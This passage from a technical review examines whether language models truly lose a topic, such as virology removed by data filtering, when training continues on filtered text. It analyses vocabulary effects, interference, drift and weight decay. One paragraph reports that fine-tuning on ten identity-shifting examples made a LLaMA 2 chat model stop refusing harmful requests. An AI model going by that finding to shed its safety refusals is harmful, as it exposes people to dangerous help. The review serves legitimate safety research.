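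Subtracting this shared movement after training recovered at most 4.6 per cent of the forgetting, while preventing it during training recovered far more. Han and colleagues attribute this to compensation, in which the rows' remaining movement had adapted to the shared shift, so removing the shift alone upset the balance. An identical shift in all the absent rows would lower their scores equally in any given context and leave their ranking relative to one another intact. That would be closer to suppression than to loss, because the model would become less likely to use the old vocabulary but would retain the information about which old word belongs where.

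### How much of the vocabulary goes missing

Korean text is an extreme case because it contains few of the tokens that English and code need. To measure this, Han and colleagues take text from the old domains and count the positions where the right token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new training text. The share of such positions is the vocabulary deficiency. It takes no training to compute, and for each of the three models they compared, a higher deficiency went with more forgetting. These are the figures for Pythia-410M:

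| New text | Vocabulary deficiency | Rise in loss on old text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 nats |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 nats |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 nats |

Forgetting increases much more from code to Korean than the difference in vocabulary would suggest, and a good part of the increase comes from the learning rate, which was $10^{-4}$ for Korean and $3\times10^{-5}$ for the others. When Han and colleagues trained the same model on code at $10^{-4}$, its loss on old text rose by 0.325 nats, about half the figure for Korean. The comparison also covers only three kinds of text per model, and Korean differs from English in more than its tokens. The measure did not predict forgetting well across models, with a rank correlation of 0.60, below the threshold of 0.7 set in advance.

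A better-controlled comparison used two sets of instructions with answers, Alpaca in English and KoAlpaca in Korean. Raising $\epsilon$ in the output layer removed 30 to 43 per cent of the forgetting caused by the Korean set, but only 6 to 15 per cent of that caused by the English set. For the English set, freezing the feed-forward layers in the body removed 28 to 45 per cent, but also reduced learning somewhat. When the new text uses familiar words, most of the forgetting therefore happens outside the output layer.

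If ordinary web text has a single topic removed, the push on absent tokens should do little damage to most knowledge of that topic. This is an inference from the results of Han and colleagues, who did not test such text. The text keeps nearly all common words, and even a rare word is occasionally the correct next word, which pulls its row back. Specialised terms are the likely exception, but they are partly protected because tokenizers split many long terms into pieces that also occur in other words. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* also kept documents that contained only one of its listed terms. The push should therefore weaken a term mainly if the term has its own token and the filter removes almost every occurrence of that token.

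### Interference through shared features

If the vocabulary is familiar, most of the remaining risk is in the body of the network, where the same weights process text on every subject. A small step there raises the loss on old material only if the old and new gradients have a negative dot product, meaning they point in partly opposite directions. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* on five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They tested each model on four sets of questions, trained it on the ones it got wrong, and counted how many of its previously correct answers became wrong.

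Among the questions whose gradients conflicted with those of the new material, most of the forgetting occurred in the third with the strongest conflict. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B forgot 36.0 per cent of that third and 0.9 per cent of the third with the weakest conflict. Models forgot more of the strongest-conflict third in all twenty combinations of model and test, though in one combination the rates were close, at 12.6 and 11.1 per cent.

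The product of the two gradients is a sum with one term per weight, and Yang and colleagues also examined those terms. In Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, 49.6 per cent of the weights had terms that helped with the old questions. The helpful terms added up to 710 in the paper's units and the harmful ones to 1,242, so the helpful terms cancelled more than half of the harmful effect and left a net conflict of 532. This is also a harsher test than training on filtered text, because the new questions had the same format as the old ones and the model got every new question wrong.

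Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, analyse how this conflict arises inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They simplify it to a memory that looks up each fact by a key, a vector representing the question. Every key is part common and part specific:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All facts share $\mu$, and $e_i$ belongs to fact $i$ alone. The number $\alpha$ says how much of the key is common. Sentences about where different people were born, for example, would have similar keys because they share most of their wording. When the model learns $n$ new facts, the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact $a$ moves at the rate

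$$\dot h_a=-\frac1n\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b\;\approx\;-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the loss on new fact $b$ with respect to that fact's hidden state, and $\bar\delta$ is the average over all the new facts. The specific parts of different keys are nearly at right angles, so mostly the common part remains. All the old facts then move together, even if they are unrelated to the new ones.

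This common movement requires overlapping keys and errors that push the same way. Palit and colleagues varied the second condition in a transformer trained on invented biographies. When the answers for new people all came from one half of the possible answers, the errors all pushed the same way, and recall of old facts with answers in the other half collapsed before partly recovering. When the new answers came from both halves, the pushes largely cancelled and recall declined slowly and steadily. The slow decline comes from small overlaps between the specific parts of the keys, which the approximation leaves out and which build up during training.

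Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts whose answers shared no first tokens with the tracked old answers. Recall of the old facts fell while the model could still recall almost none of the new ones. Removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost facts, so the common movement was the main cause here too.

Palit and colleagues' account of the output layer seems to contradict that of Han and colleagues. They find that the output rows of old answers hardly change, because these rows receive a gradient only while the model still assigns those answers some probability on the new facts. But they trained the simplified memory with plain gradient descent, which takes a tiny step when the gradient is tiny. Adam would take a much larger step.

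Ordinary filtered text resembles the case where knowledge declines only slowly. Its keys overlap with those of the missing topic, but its answers cover almost the whole vocabulary. The errors left after pretraining are also mostly unpredictable and should have little in common.

Interference also depends on how much of its capacity a model has already used. According to Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, a transformer can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They fine-tuned small language models on Spanish while penalising changes in the models' predictions on text the models had generated. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve only by losing some of its English. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, at about 80 tokens per parameter,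 are much nearer to the first case. However, Marek and colleagues note that some small models designed to be cheap to run now get up to 60,000. In such a model, training on even familiar retained text might gradually take over capacity that the missing topic had occupied.

### The size of the effect when old and new text are similar

The closest large-scale measurement comes from *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on 114 monthly snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024, one after another. In the longest runs, a 3-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 110 billion tokens from the first month and then trained on about 2.9 billion from each later month. Without replay, its average loss on months it had already trained on was 0.055 to 0.082 nats higher than that of a model trained on all the months together. At the upper end, it gave the right token about 8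 per cent less probability on average. The rise of 0.657 nats after training on Korean corresponds to 48 per cent less.

These figures include more than forgetting. The comparison model had seen all the months, so the gap also reflects anything the sequential model learned less well to begin with. Replay gives some idea of how much of the gap is forgetting. When half of each month's tokens came from earlier months, the gap fell from 0.082 to 0.007 nats under the same learning-rate schedule, so lack of rehearsal probably explains most of it.

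Forgetting seems to affect facts less than the average token. Li and colleagues also measured the loss on proper nouns in Wikipedia passages that had not changed between versions. The gap was 0.010 to 0.026 nats without replay and 0.017 or less with half replay. They suggest that much of the forgetting on general web pages concerns things like formatting, and that later snapshots repeat the lasting facts. Filtered text would not repeat a removed topic's facts, so this result is limited as evidence about removed topics.

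The documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, is closer to a disappearing topic because the relevant pages are most prominent in the earlier snapshots. Without replay, the models got better at predicting the documentation until about 2016 and then gradually worse until 2024. On its earlier versions, the gap to the model trained on all months averaged 0.054 nats without replay and 0.029 with half replay. Some pages about NumPy remained in the later snapshots, so performance might have declined more if a filter had removed them all.

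## Why does a model stop showing knowledge long before it loses it?

A rise in loss on old text, like the one in the monthly web snapshots, means a model has become worse at predicting that text. The model may still have the knowledge behind those predictions, because very little training can change what a model does. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model that at first refused every harmful request in a safety test. After ten passes through ten examples designed to shift its identity, it refused none. The paper calls it implausible that so little training could cancel the effect of about 100,000 earlier safety examples.

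To tell hidden knowledge from lost knowledge, researchers need to know exactly what a model knew beforehand. Luo and colleagues made this possible by using their artificial grammar.

### A grammar with removable rules

The grammar, called the Random Hierarchy Model, starts each sequence with one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols. It then replaces each of those with another pair, and so on, until four rounds have produced 16 symbols. The model reads these 16 as tokens, while the symbols from earlier rounds stay hidden. In the main experiment, each hidden symbol had six possible pairs, and the grammar chose among them with equal probability. The six pairs work like synonyms because they all stand for the same hidden symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols, so each sequence has exactly one tree of hidden symbols.

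This grammar can produce $24\times6^{15}$ sequences, or about 11 trillion. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on 128 million of them, so it had to learn the rules to predict new sequences well. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. This stage ran for up to ten million steps, ten times as long as the original training. They didn't replay earlier data or explicitly penalize use of the deleted rules.

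The new data was still strong evidence against those rules. Each kept pair now appeared a third of the time instead of a sixth, in places where a deleted pair could have been. Filtered web text seldom contains such direct replacements for a missing topic, so the output should change faster in this experiment than on web text.

### Three ways to look for a deleted rule

To measure generation, Luo and colleagues had the model generate 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint. They used the original grammar to parse each sequence into a tree and measured the share of nodes that used a deleted rule, which was about half at the start.

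To measure representation, they took a sequence $x$ made with kept rules and replaced one pair with a deleted synonym, which gave a sequence $x'$ with the same hidden symbol. They compared the model's hidden states for the two at the position from which it predicts the last token:

$$q=\frac1d\,\mathbb E\big[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(x')\big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the hidden state, and the hat means each value is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the unmodified sequences. A $q$ near 1 means the model still treats the deleted pair as a synonym of the kept one. For comparison, they also measured how similar the hidden states were after swapping in a different symbol. As a check, they trained a simple linear classifier to read the hidden symbol from the states of sequences with only kept rules, then tested it on sequences with a deleted rule. Guessing would be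 right about 4 per cent of the time.

The third measurement was the loss on the last token, taken on three sets of sequences. The first set used only kept rules, and the second used only deleted rules. The third used deleted rules only in the context, so the model had to understand them to find the right continuation, which followed the kept rules. This third set is like testing whether someone who no longer speaks a language can still follow a conversation in it.

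### What disappeared and when

The deleted rules' share of the output soon fell from about one half to almost zero at every level of the tree. It fell first for the rules that produce the visible tokens and last for those at the top. The model wrote some ungrammatical sequences during the change, but these later became rare, so it had switched to the kept rules rather than broken down.

All this time $q$ stayed close to 1. It began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps, and then moved towards the value for a different symbol. The model had learned the levels of the grammar one after another, but its representations of the three levels tested began to degrade at about the same time.

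The loss followed the same two stages. On sequences made entirely of deleted rules, the loss rose early, as the model assigned those rules less probability. When deleted rules appeared only in the context, the loss stayed close to the lowest possible value for much longer and rose only when $q$ fell.

When Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of sequences from the original grammar, it nearly always wrote the second half with kept rules, even when the first half contained deleted ones. The exception was the rule at the top of the tree, which joins the two halves. Some first halves had no valid continuation under the kept rules, and for these the model used a deleted rule or made an error. Much later, it began to write second halves that did not fit the first. Nearly all of these mismatches occurred when the first half contained deleted rules, which the model could no longer parse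 by then.

Luo and colleagues also retrained the model on the original grammar, using a single random seed, and the results were less clear. After the model had suppressed the deleted rules but before it lost their representations, it relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a network starting from random weights, with the greatest advantage at the top level. From the latest checkpoint, it kept this advantage only at the top level. The rules for visible tokens always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because a new network learns them within a few steps, while the old one had to undo its suppression first. Relearning times also began to grow while the linear classifier was still almost perfectly accurate, so slow relearning can come from strong suppression as well as from lost knowledge.

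### Why the output changes quickly

To stop using a rule, a model only has to change which tokens it predicts from a hidden symbol. It can keep its ability to recognise that symbol. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model that has fixed features and a trainable output layer. In its first step, the score of token $y$ given hidden symbol $h$ changes in proportion to

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid h)-p_{\text{old}}(y\mid h)$$

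For two neighbouring tokens this difference is large. The probability of a kept successor rises from about one sixth to one third, and that of a deleted one falls from one sixth to zero. Tokens joined only through a higher level of the tree are connected by many paths, whose effects partly average out. If the grammar keeps $k$ rules per symbol, the typical difference at level $\ell$ shrinks roughly as $k^{-\ell/2}$, so suppression should take time proportional to $k^{\ell/2}$. With three kept rules, each level should take about 1.7 times as long as the one below, and the top level about five times as long as the bottom.

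The measured times fit this pattern, but the argument justifies it only for the bottom level. Luo and colleagues also trained a version of the network whose features could not change. This version matched the full network's timing at the bottom level but was slower at the others. So some features do change during suppression, even though the model still treats synonyms alike.

### How noise moves the weights

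Luo and colleagues attribute the later loss of representations to drift. Under Adam, a weight whose gradient always has the same sign moves by about $\eta$ per step, or about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps.

If the sign is random, most of the movement cancels. Write step $i$ as $\eta s_i$, where $s_i$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average total movement is zero, but the average of its square is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^t s_i\Big)^2\Big]=\eta^2\sum_i\mathbb E[s_i^2]+\eta^2\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbb E[s_is_j]=\eta^2t$$

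because the products of independent signs average to zero. The typical distance is therefore $\eta\sqrt t$. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and 10,000 steps, a consistent gradient moves a weight by about 1, and noise moves it by about 0.01.

Adam's running mean makes each random step smaller than $\eta$, but it also spreads each gradient over many steps. Each gradient's contributions add up to about one full step, so the total distance is still about $\eta\sqrt t$.

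Turning the formulas round gives the number of steps that a weight needs to move a given distance $D$: $D/\eta$ for a consistent gradient and $(D/\eta)^2$ for noise. For a distance of 0.01:

| Learning rate | Steps with a consistent gradient | Steps with noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-4}$ | 33 | 1,100 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 330 | 110,000 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

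A consistent gradient drives suppression, so cutting the learning rate tenfold makes suppression take ten times as long. If noise drives the loss of representations, the same cut makes that loss take a hundred times as long.

Real gradients usually combine a consistent part with noise. If the consistent part is a fraction $r$ of the gradient's typical size, it moves the weight by about $r\eta t$ over $t$ steps, which exceeds the movement from noise after $1/r^2$ steps. If $r$ is 1 per cent, that takes 10,000 steps. Noise can therefore dominate a long training run only where the consistent part is almost zero.

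### Testing the explanation

Luo and colleagues used the different dependence on the learning rate to test for drift, repeating the extra training at learning rates of $3\times10^{-4}$, $10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$. The curves for the share of deleted rules coincided when plotted against the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The curves for $q$ and for the linear classifier coincided only when plotted against the number of steps multiplied by the square of the learning rate. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their starting point grew roughly as $\sqrt t$, as expected for accumulated noise.

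Another possible cause was that training keeps suppressing the deleted rules long after they have become rare. To remove this suppression, Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was more than 8 nats below the highest score at that position, meaning that its probability was less than about 1/3,000 of the top token's. With this loss, the share of deleted rules stopped falling at a small value, but $q$ declined along the same curve as before, so the decline did not depend on further suppression.

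They also pulled every weight a small way back towards its pretrained value $\theta_0$ at each step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\lambda(\theta_0-\theta)$$

A strong enough pull toward $\theta_0$ kept the linear classifier's accuracy close to 1 for the whole run, and a weak one delayed its fall. The deleted rules vanished from the output just as quickly as without the pull, so suppression needs only a small movement of the weights. By the random-walk formula, the pull stops the typical distance from $\theta_0$ of a weight that moves only by noise from growing past about $\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$, which is 0.02 for a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a $\lambda$ of 0.1. Weight decay, which applies the same pull toward zero, made the representations fail sooner.

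### Movement along flat directions

Drift can build up only in directions where training on the text doesn't reverse it. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) analyse weights that have reached a connected set of solutions with equally low loss, like the floor of a valley. The gradient pushes the weights back when noise moves them up the sides, but nothing pushes them back when they move along the floor, in directions called flat.

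The noise can also move the weights steadily along the floor. It keeps them at a typical distance of $\sqrt\eta$ from the floor, and where the valley changes shape, these deviations produce a small average push towards places where the sides are less steep. The push is proportional to the square of the deviation, and so to $\eta$. Each update multiplies the push by the learning rate, so the weights move by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$ per step, and a large effect takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, derive the same timescale for Adam, which first takes on the order of $1/\eta$ steps to reach the floor.

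The learning-rate test alone cannot distinguish a random walk from this systematic slide, because both depend on the square of the learning rate. The distance grows as $\sqrt t$, which favours the random walk, since a steady slide would make it grow in proportion to $t$. But that distance covers all the weights, so a slide in the few directions that matter for the deleted rules could go unnoticed.

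Drift can also scale with the cube of the learning rate $\eta$ instead of the square. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, found that drift under plain gradient descent was proportional to $\eta^3$, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate would slow it a thousandfold. In their linear network, the noise has a component along the floor only when earlier noise has pushed the weights off it, which adds another factor of $\eta$. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, showed that in general drift scales with $\eta^2$ if some gradient noise points along the flat direction even at a solution, and with $\eta^3$ if none does. He also showed that inputs a network has learned to ignore can still make its representations of other inputs drift, and that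 this drift is faster when the ignored inputs are more varied. By the same mechanism, text on unrelated subjects could disturb a language model's representation of a topic missing from its training text.

However, representations can change without knowledge being lost. In the network that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov studied, drift rotates the hidden states while the next layer rotates to match, so the outputs stay the same for every input. Forgetting requires the weights to move in directions that change the loss on the missing topic but not on the retained text. Frequent inputs also drifted more slowly than rarer ones in that network, which suggests that a topic's representation is least stable when the topic no longer appears.

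### A bilingual model that forgot French

Luo and colleagues then trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on English and French. They machine-translated every sentence of documents in both languages and chose the language of each sentence at random, so a text could switch languages from one sentence to the next. After 3.28 billion tokens, they continued training on English documents only for 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate of $6\times10^{-5}$.

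The model stopped generating French well before step 100. To track its representations of French, Luo and colleagues compared the hidden state of a French sentence with that of the same words shuffled. If the two become more alike, the model is losing its ability to represent what makes the sentence coherent. The similarity began to rise quickly after about 100 steps, so the representations lasted only a little longer than the output.

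Two further tests confirmed the loss. Before step 100, a relevant French passage helped the model predict the next English sentence as much as a relevant English passage did. By the end of the run, the French passage helped barely more than it would have helped a model that had never seen French. In the other test, Luo and colleagues took copies of the model from different steps and trained them on both languages again. The copy from step 100 recovered its French almost at once, but copies from step 1,000 or later needed nearly as much training as a model that knew only English. Those later copies and the English-only model still learned French faster than a network with random weights.

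By the relearning test, this small model had lost most of its French after a thousand steps, which is about 33 million tokens, or 1 per cent of the original training. Luo and colleagues found similar changes in output and representation when they removed English instead, used Turkish in place of French, or trained without weight decay.

Noise is a less convincing explanation here than it was for the grammar. In 100 steps at this learning rate, noise moves a weight by about 0.0006, whereas a consistent gradient can move it ten times as far. There were also strong consistent gradients, because French had made up half of the text. Removing it could leave a push against French as strong as French's own gradient. For the topic filtered out in *Deep Ignorance*, the push would be only about 9 per cent as strong as the topic's own gradient.

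The vocabulary also differs, because all 24 of the grammar's tokens remained in use after the deletions, whereas English text lacks many French tokens. Training on English therefore lowered those tokens' probabilities through the softmax. Because this model had tied embeddings, the same updates also changed how it read French words. Interference and the vocabulary effect could therefore have damaged its French before drift had time to matter. Luo and colleagues report the learning-rate sweep only for the grammar. Repeating it for French would help identify the cause, because halving the learning rate should double the time until the French is lost if consistent gradients are responsible, and quadruple it if noise is.

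### Larger models and ordinary text

The experiment closest to current practice used two existing code models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues rewrote 835,104 Python files so that they contained only one style of indentation or of string formatting, then trained the models on them for 30,000 steps, or about 1.95 billion tokens. The old styles disappeared from the output before their representations changed, but only "in limited cases". A formatting style also differs a lot from a topic, because every indented line in the new files shows the model what to write instead of a tab. Filtered text seldom supplies such replacements, so training on it may do little even to suppress the missing topic when a prompt brings it up.

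Slow loss can have causes other than noise. In Palit and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies, recall of old facts collapsed, then partly recovered because transformers divide each hidden state by its overall size. This division makes a large shared shift obscure what distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shift interfered with them too, so training reversed it. At the lowest point of the collapse in their simplified memory, the right answer for most old facts still ranked first among the answers in the old facts' half of the vocabulary.

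During the slow decline that followed, each old fact's hidden state in the simplified memory moved towards the answers of the new facts whose keys overlapped most with its own. The speed of this interference should depend on $\eta t$ if the steps are small. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared change in the transformer's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Filtered web text also teaches a model new facts, so interference may erode its knowledge of a topic before noise does. That would make a low learning rate less protective than the hundredfold figure suggests.

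Large models also use much larger batches. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that under plain gradient descent, noise-driven movement is inversely proportional to batch size and stops once the network has learned a pattern, unless the targets are noisy, as they always are in language. Adam removes much of the benefit of a larger batch, because when a gradient is almost all noise, its running mean and the square root of the running average of its square shrink together, so the step stays about the same size. But a larger batch still means fewer steps for the same amount of text. The grammar experiment used about 2,000 tokens per step and the bilingual one about 33,000, compared with 4.2 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

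At that last batch size, a billion tokens take about 240 steps. At the peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, noise would move a weight as far in those steps as in 6,000 steps of the bilingual experiment, well past the point where French became hard to relearn. At a tenth of that rate, noise would move the weight only as far as in 60 steps of that experiment, before French representations began to degrade. The comparison assumes that noise caused the French loss and that a larger model is just as sensitive to the same movement, and both assumptions may be wrong.

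Some evidence suggests that longer training makes representations more durable. Representations of deleted rules lasted longer when the grammar had eight or ten alternatives per symbol instead of six. Luo and colleagues had pretrained those networks for ten times as many steps, and the networks' weights were larger, so a change of the same size was proportionally smaller. But the grammars also differed, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these differences protected the knowledge.

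## How much does weight decay erase?

Weight decay does not depend on the text, so the learning-rate schedule and the decay strength are enough to calculate how much of an unused weight remains after any number of steps. At the usual settings, most of it remains after all but the longest runs of continued training on filtered text.

### How an old update fades

Write $u_t$ for AdamW's normalised update, $\hat m_t/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)$, so that each step is $w_t=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_{t-1}-\eta_t u_t$. Every step multiplies whatever earlier steps left behind by $1-\eta_t\lambda$. Of an update made at step $s$, the fraction that survives at step $T$ is

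$$S_{s,T}=\prod_{i=s+1}^{T}(1-\eta_i\lambda)\;\approx\;\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i=s+1}^{T}\eta_i\Big)$$

The approximation uses $\ln(1-x)\approx-x$, which is very accurate here because $\eta\lambda$ is usually below one ten-thousandth. For a given $\lambda$, only the sum of the learning rates matters, so 10,000 steps at $3\times10^{-4}$ shrink a weight as much as 100,000 steps at $3\times10^{-5}$. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, call this product the cumulative weight decay. They use it to write the final weights as the faded starting weights plus all the faded updates:

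$$w_T=S_{0,T}\,w_0-\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_{t,T}\,\eta_t u_t$$

This is a moving average, as Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed by rearranging a single step:

$$w_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1}+\eta\lambda\left(-\frac{u_t}{\lambda}\right)$$

Under weight decay, the weights are a running average of past updates. This average covers roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, and an update of that age retains 37 per cent of its original size. Adam's running mean of the gradient has the same form but covers only about ten steps. At the peak settings of *Deep Ignorance*, the weights average updates over about 33,000 steps, or a quarter of the run. During a filtered continuation, updates from text without the topic gradually replace older ones in this average.

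Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, worked out how much each update contributes to the final weights under any learning-rate schedule. Lowering the rate towards zero gives the last updates less influence than a constant rate would and preserves more of the earlier ones, so the final weights average over more of the run. By the end of training, weight decay has almost stopped, and continuing from the checkpoint at its final learning rate would erase almost nothing.

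Bergsma and colleagues also note that the moving-average view leaves out how each update depends on the weights at the time. When training continues on filtered text, the new updates are computed from weights already trained on the topic, so the model may differ from one trained on filtered text from the start, even after the old updates have faded.

### What the retained text builds back up

In the three-weight example, the part of the old weights orthogonal to the general input is $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. Weight decay multiplies this part by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, and training on the general data does not restore it. Weight decay also shrinks the part along the general input, but this creates an error on the general example, so the gradient pushes the prediction back up. With $\lambda=0.1$, the two effects balance when the general prediction is about 1.90 instead of 2.

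With weight decay, the topic prediction starts at 2 and falls towards 0.95, where training from zero also ends. It is still 1.69 after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$. Interference left the gap between the two models unchanged, but decay slowly closes it.

Under Adam, a very weak signal is enough to maintain a weight. Decay removes $\eta\lambda|w|$ per step, and a full-sized update adds $\eta$, so the normalised updates only need to average $\lambda|w|$ in the right direction. For a weight of 0.02 and $\lambda=0.1$, this is 0.002, so the consistent part of the gradient can be as small as 0.2 per cent of the gradient's typical size. If the retained text covers biology, the weights that virology shares with the rest of biology should easily get this much signal. Even a few passing mentions of virology may maintain some of the weights specific to it.

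The input embeddings of absent tokens come closest to being changed by weight decay alone, provided the model does not tie them to the output table. In *Why Can't the MiniMax LLM Say "Ma Jiaqi"?*, the AI company MiniMax investigated rare tokens that its model had stopped producing. It compared their input embeddings before and after supervised fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example responses, and found virtually no difference. MiniMax explains that the input embeddings of extremely rare tokens receive almost no effective gradient, which leaves only the weak effect of weight decay.

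### How long it takes

The table gives the fraction of an unused weight that survives with $\lambda=0.1$, a constant learning rate and PyTorch's convention for the decay.

| Learning rate | Left after 10,000 steps | Steps until half is left | Steps until 5% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-4}$ | 74% | 23,000 | 100,000 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 90% | 69,000 | 300,000 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 97% | 231,000 | 1,000,000 |
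| $10^{-5}$ | 99% | 693,000 | 3,000,000 |

At the batch size of *Deep Ignorance*, 10,000 steps use 42 billion tokens. Shrinking an unused weight to 5 per cent of its original value takes about 420 billion tokens at the highest learning rate in the table, or three quarters of the original training run, and 4.2 trillion at $3\times10^{-5}$. Continuing training for one billion tokens, or about 240 steps, leaves 99.3 per cent of the weight even at $3\times10^{-4}$. Weight decay erases less when the learning rate falls during the run. If the rate falls linearly from $3\times10^{-4}$ to zero over 10,000 steps, 86 per cent of the weight remains, compared with 74 per cent at a constant rate.

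A model can also still give the right answer after the weights behind it have shrunk a lot. Suppose that topic-only weights in the output layer put the score of the right token 5 nats above that of its nearest rival, which makes it 148 times as probable. When the weights have shrunk to 74 per cent of their original size, the lead is 3.7 nats and the right token is still about 41 times as probable. At 5 per cent, the lead is 0.25 nats. The right token still ranks first, but a small change from interference or drift could reverse the order.

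Knowledge that passes through several layers can fade faster than any single weight. In the two-layer linear network, the prediction is a product of weights from both layers. If the retained text doesn't reinforce the topic's weights in either layer, the prediction is multiplied by the square of the fraction of each weight that survives. After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, 55 per cent of the prediction would be left with two such layers and 41 per cent with three.

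### Measured forgetting and the formula

Bordt and colleagues tested the formula on a language model with 124 million weights. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into its training, they inserted questions from standard benchmarks, some of them 144 times. They then continued training on ordinary text with four decay strengths, keeping everything else the same. They measured how much the model retained by comparing its loss on the inserted questions with its loss on similar questions it had not been trained on.

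Stronger decay made the model forget faster. The plotted forgetting curves cover 120 steps for the strongest decay and 62,500 for the weakest, the usual 0.1. In all four runs, the advantage on the inserted questions shrank faster than the cumulative weight decay, so the formula gave an upper limit on how much the model remembered, at least for repeated questions in a small model.

Models can forget without weight decay, however. When Bordt and colleagues repeated their original forgetting experiment with $\lambda=0$ instead of 0.1, the model still forgot a great deal, but somewhat more slowly. The difference was clearest for questions the model had seen 144 times. After 12.5 billion tokens of further training, its accuracy advantage on these questions was gone with ordinary decay but still statistically significant without it. So in this experiment, other processes caused much of the forgetting,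 and decay helped remove the remaining advantage.

The formula can't separate these causes because it tracks only the direct contribution of an update. Interference or drift can cancel that contribution long before decay has shrunk it, and several layers shrinking together would have a similar effect. The formula is also riskier to use as an upper limit for a whole topic than for a benchmark question. A topic shares many features with the retained text, and training on that text may keep rebuilding them, so knowledge of the topic could outlast the updates that first created it.

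### Estimates for large training runs

Calculating cumulative decay requires only the learning-rate schedule and $\lambda$, so Bordt and colleagues also estimated it for models too expensive for them to retrain. For OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, they estimate that the direct contributions from the first 40 per cent of training have decayed to zero by the end. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, they estimate the same for the first 10 per cent, assuming Meta used a weight decay of 0.1. In their own 124-million-weight model, even the contribution of the random starting weights had not quite decayed to zero.

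Bordt and colleagues conclude that these large models have probably forgotten the data from those early stages. They call this analysis heuristic and caution that early data also affect later training. An early document changes the weights, which alters every later gradient, so the document can still influence the model after its own update has decayed away.

Neither estimate implies that a finished model has forgotten a subject that appeared early in training, because documents on most subjects appear throughout pretraining and the later ones still contribute directly to the weights. During continued training on filtered text, these later contributions would have to decay too. OLMo-7B trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, so contributions from the 40 per cent mark had another 1.5 trillion tokens to decay. Continued training at a higher average learning rate could achieve the same decay with fewer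 tokens, but the run would still be very long.

### Why two experiments on decay seem to disagree

Han and colleagues continued training models on Korean text and found that weight decay had little effect on forgetting. Switching it off made essentially no difference in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and in Pythia-410M any effect was within the variation between random seeds. With three seeds, for example, raising $\epsilon$ in the output layer removed 39.2 per cent of the forgetting with a decay of 0.1 and 29.0 per cent without decay. With six seeds the order reversed, to 32.7 per cent with decay and 38.4 per cent without.

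Luo and colleagues found that strong weight decay had a large effect in their artificial grammar. The model lost its representations of the deleted rules after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, sooner than noise alone would have destroyed them. With weaker decay, $1/(\eta\lambda)$ exceeded the number of steps noise took to destroy the representations, and they failed only slightly sooner than in a run with no decay. The model stopped generating the deleted rules equally fast at every decay strength, because it stopped long before decay could matter.

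Both results fit the formula. Han and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, so with a decay of 0.1, $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is 100,000 steps. Their 40 million tokens would last that long only if each batch contained just 400 tokens. If the batches contained about 33,000 tokens, as in Luo and colleagues' bilingual experiment, the run would take about 1,200 steps and decay would remove only 1.2 per cent of an unused weight. The grammar runs used the same learning rate but lasted up to ten million steps, which is a hundred times $1/(\eta\lambda)$ at a decay of 0.1.

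The bilingual model lost its French in about 1,000 steps. Over that many steps, a weight decay of 0.1 would remove only 0.6 per cent of a weight, which is consistent with the model also losing its French without decay.

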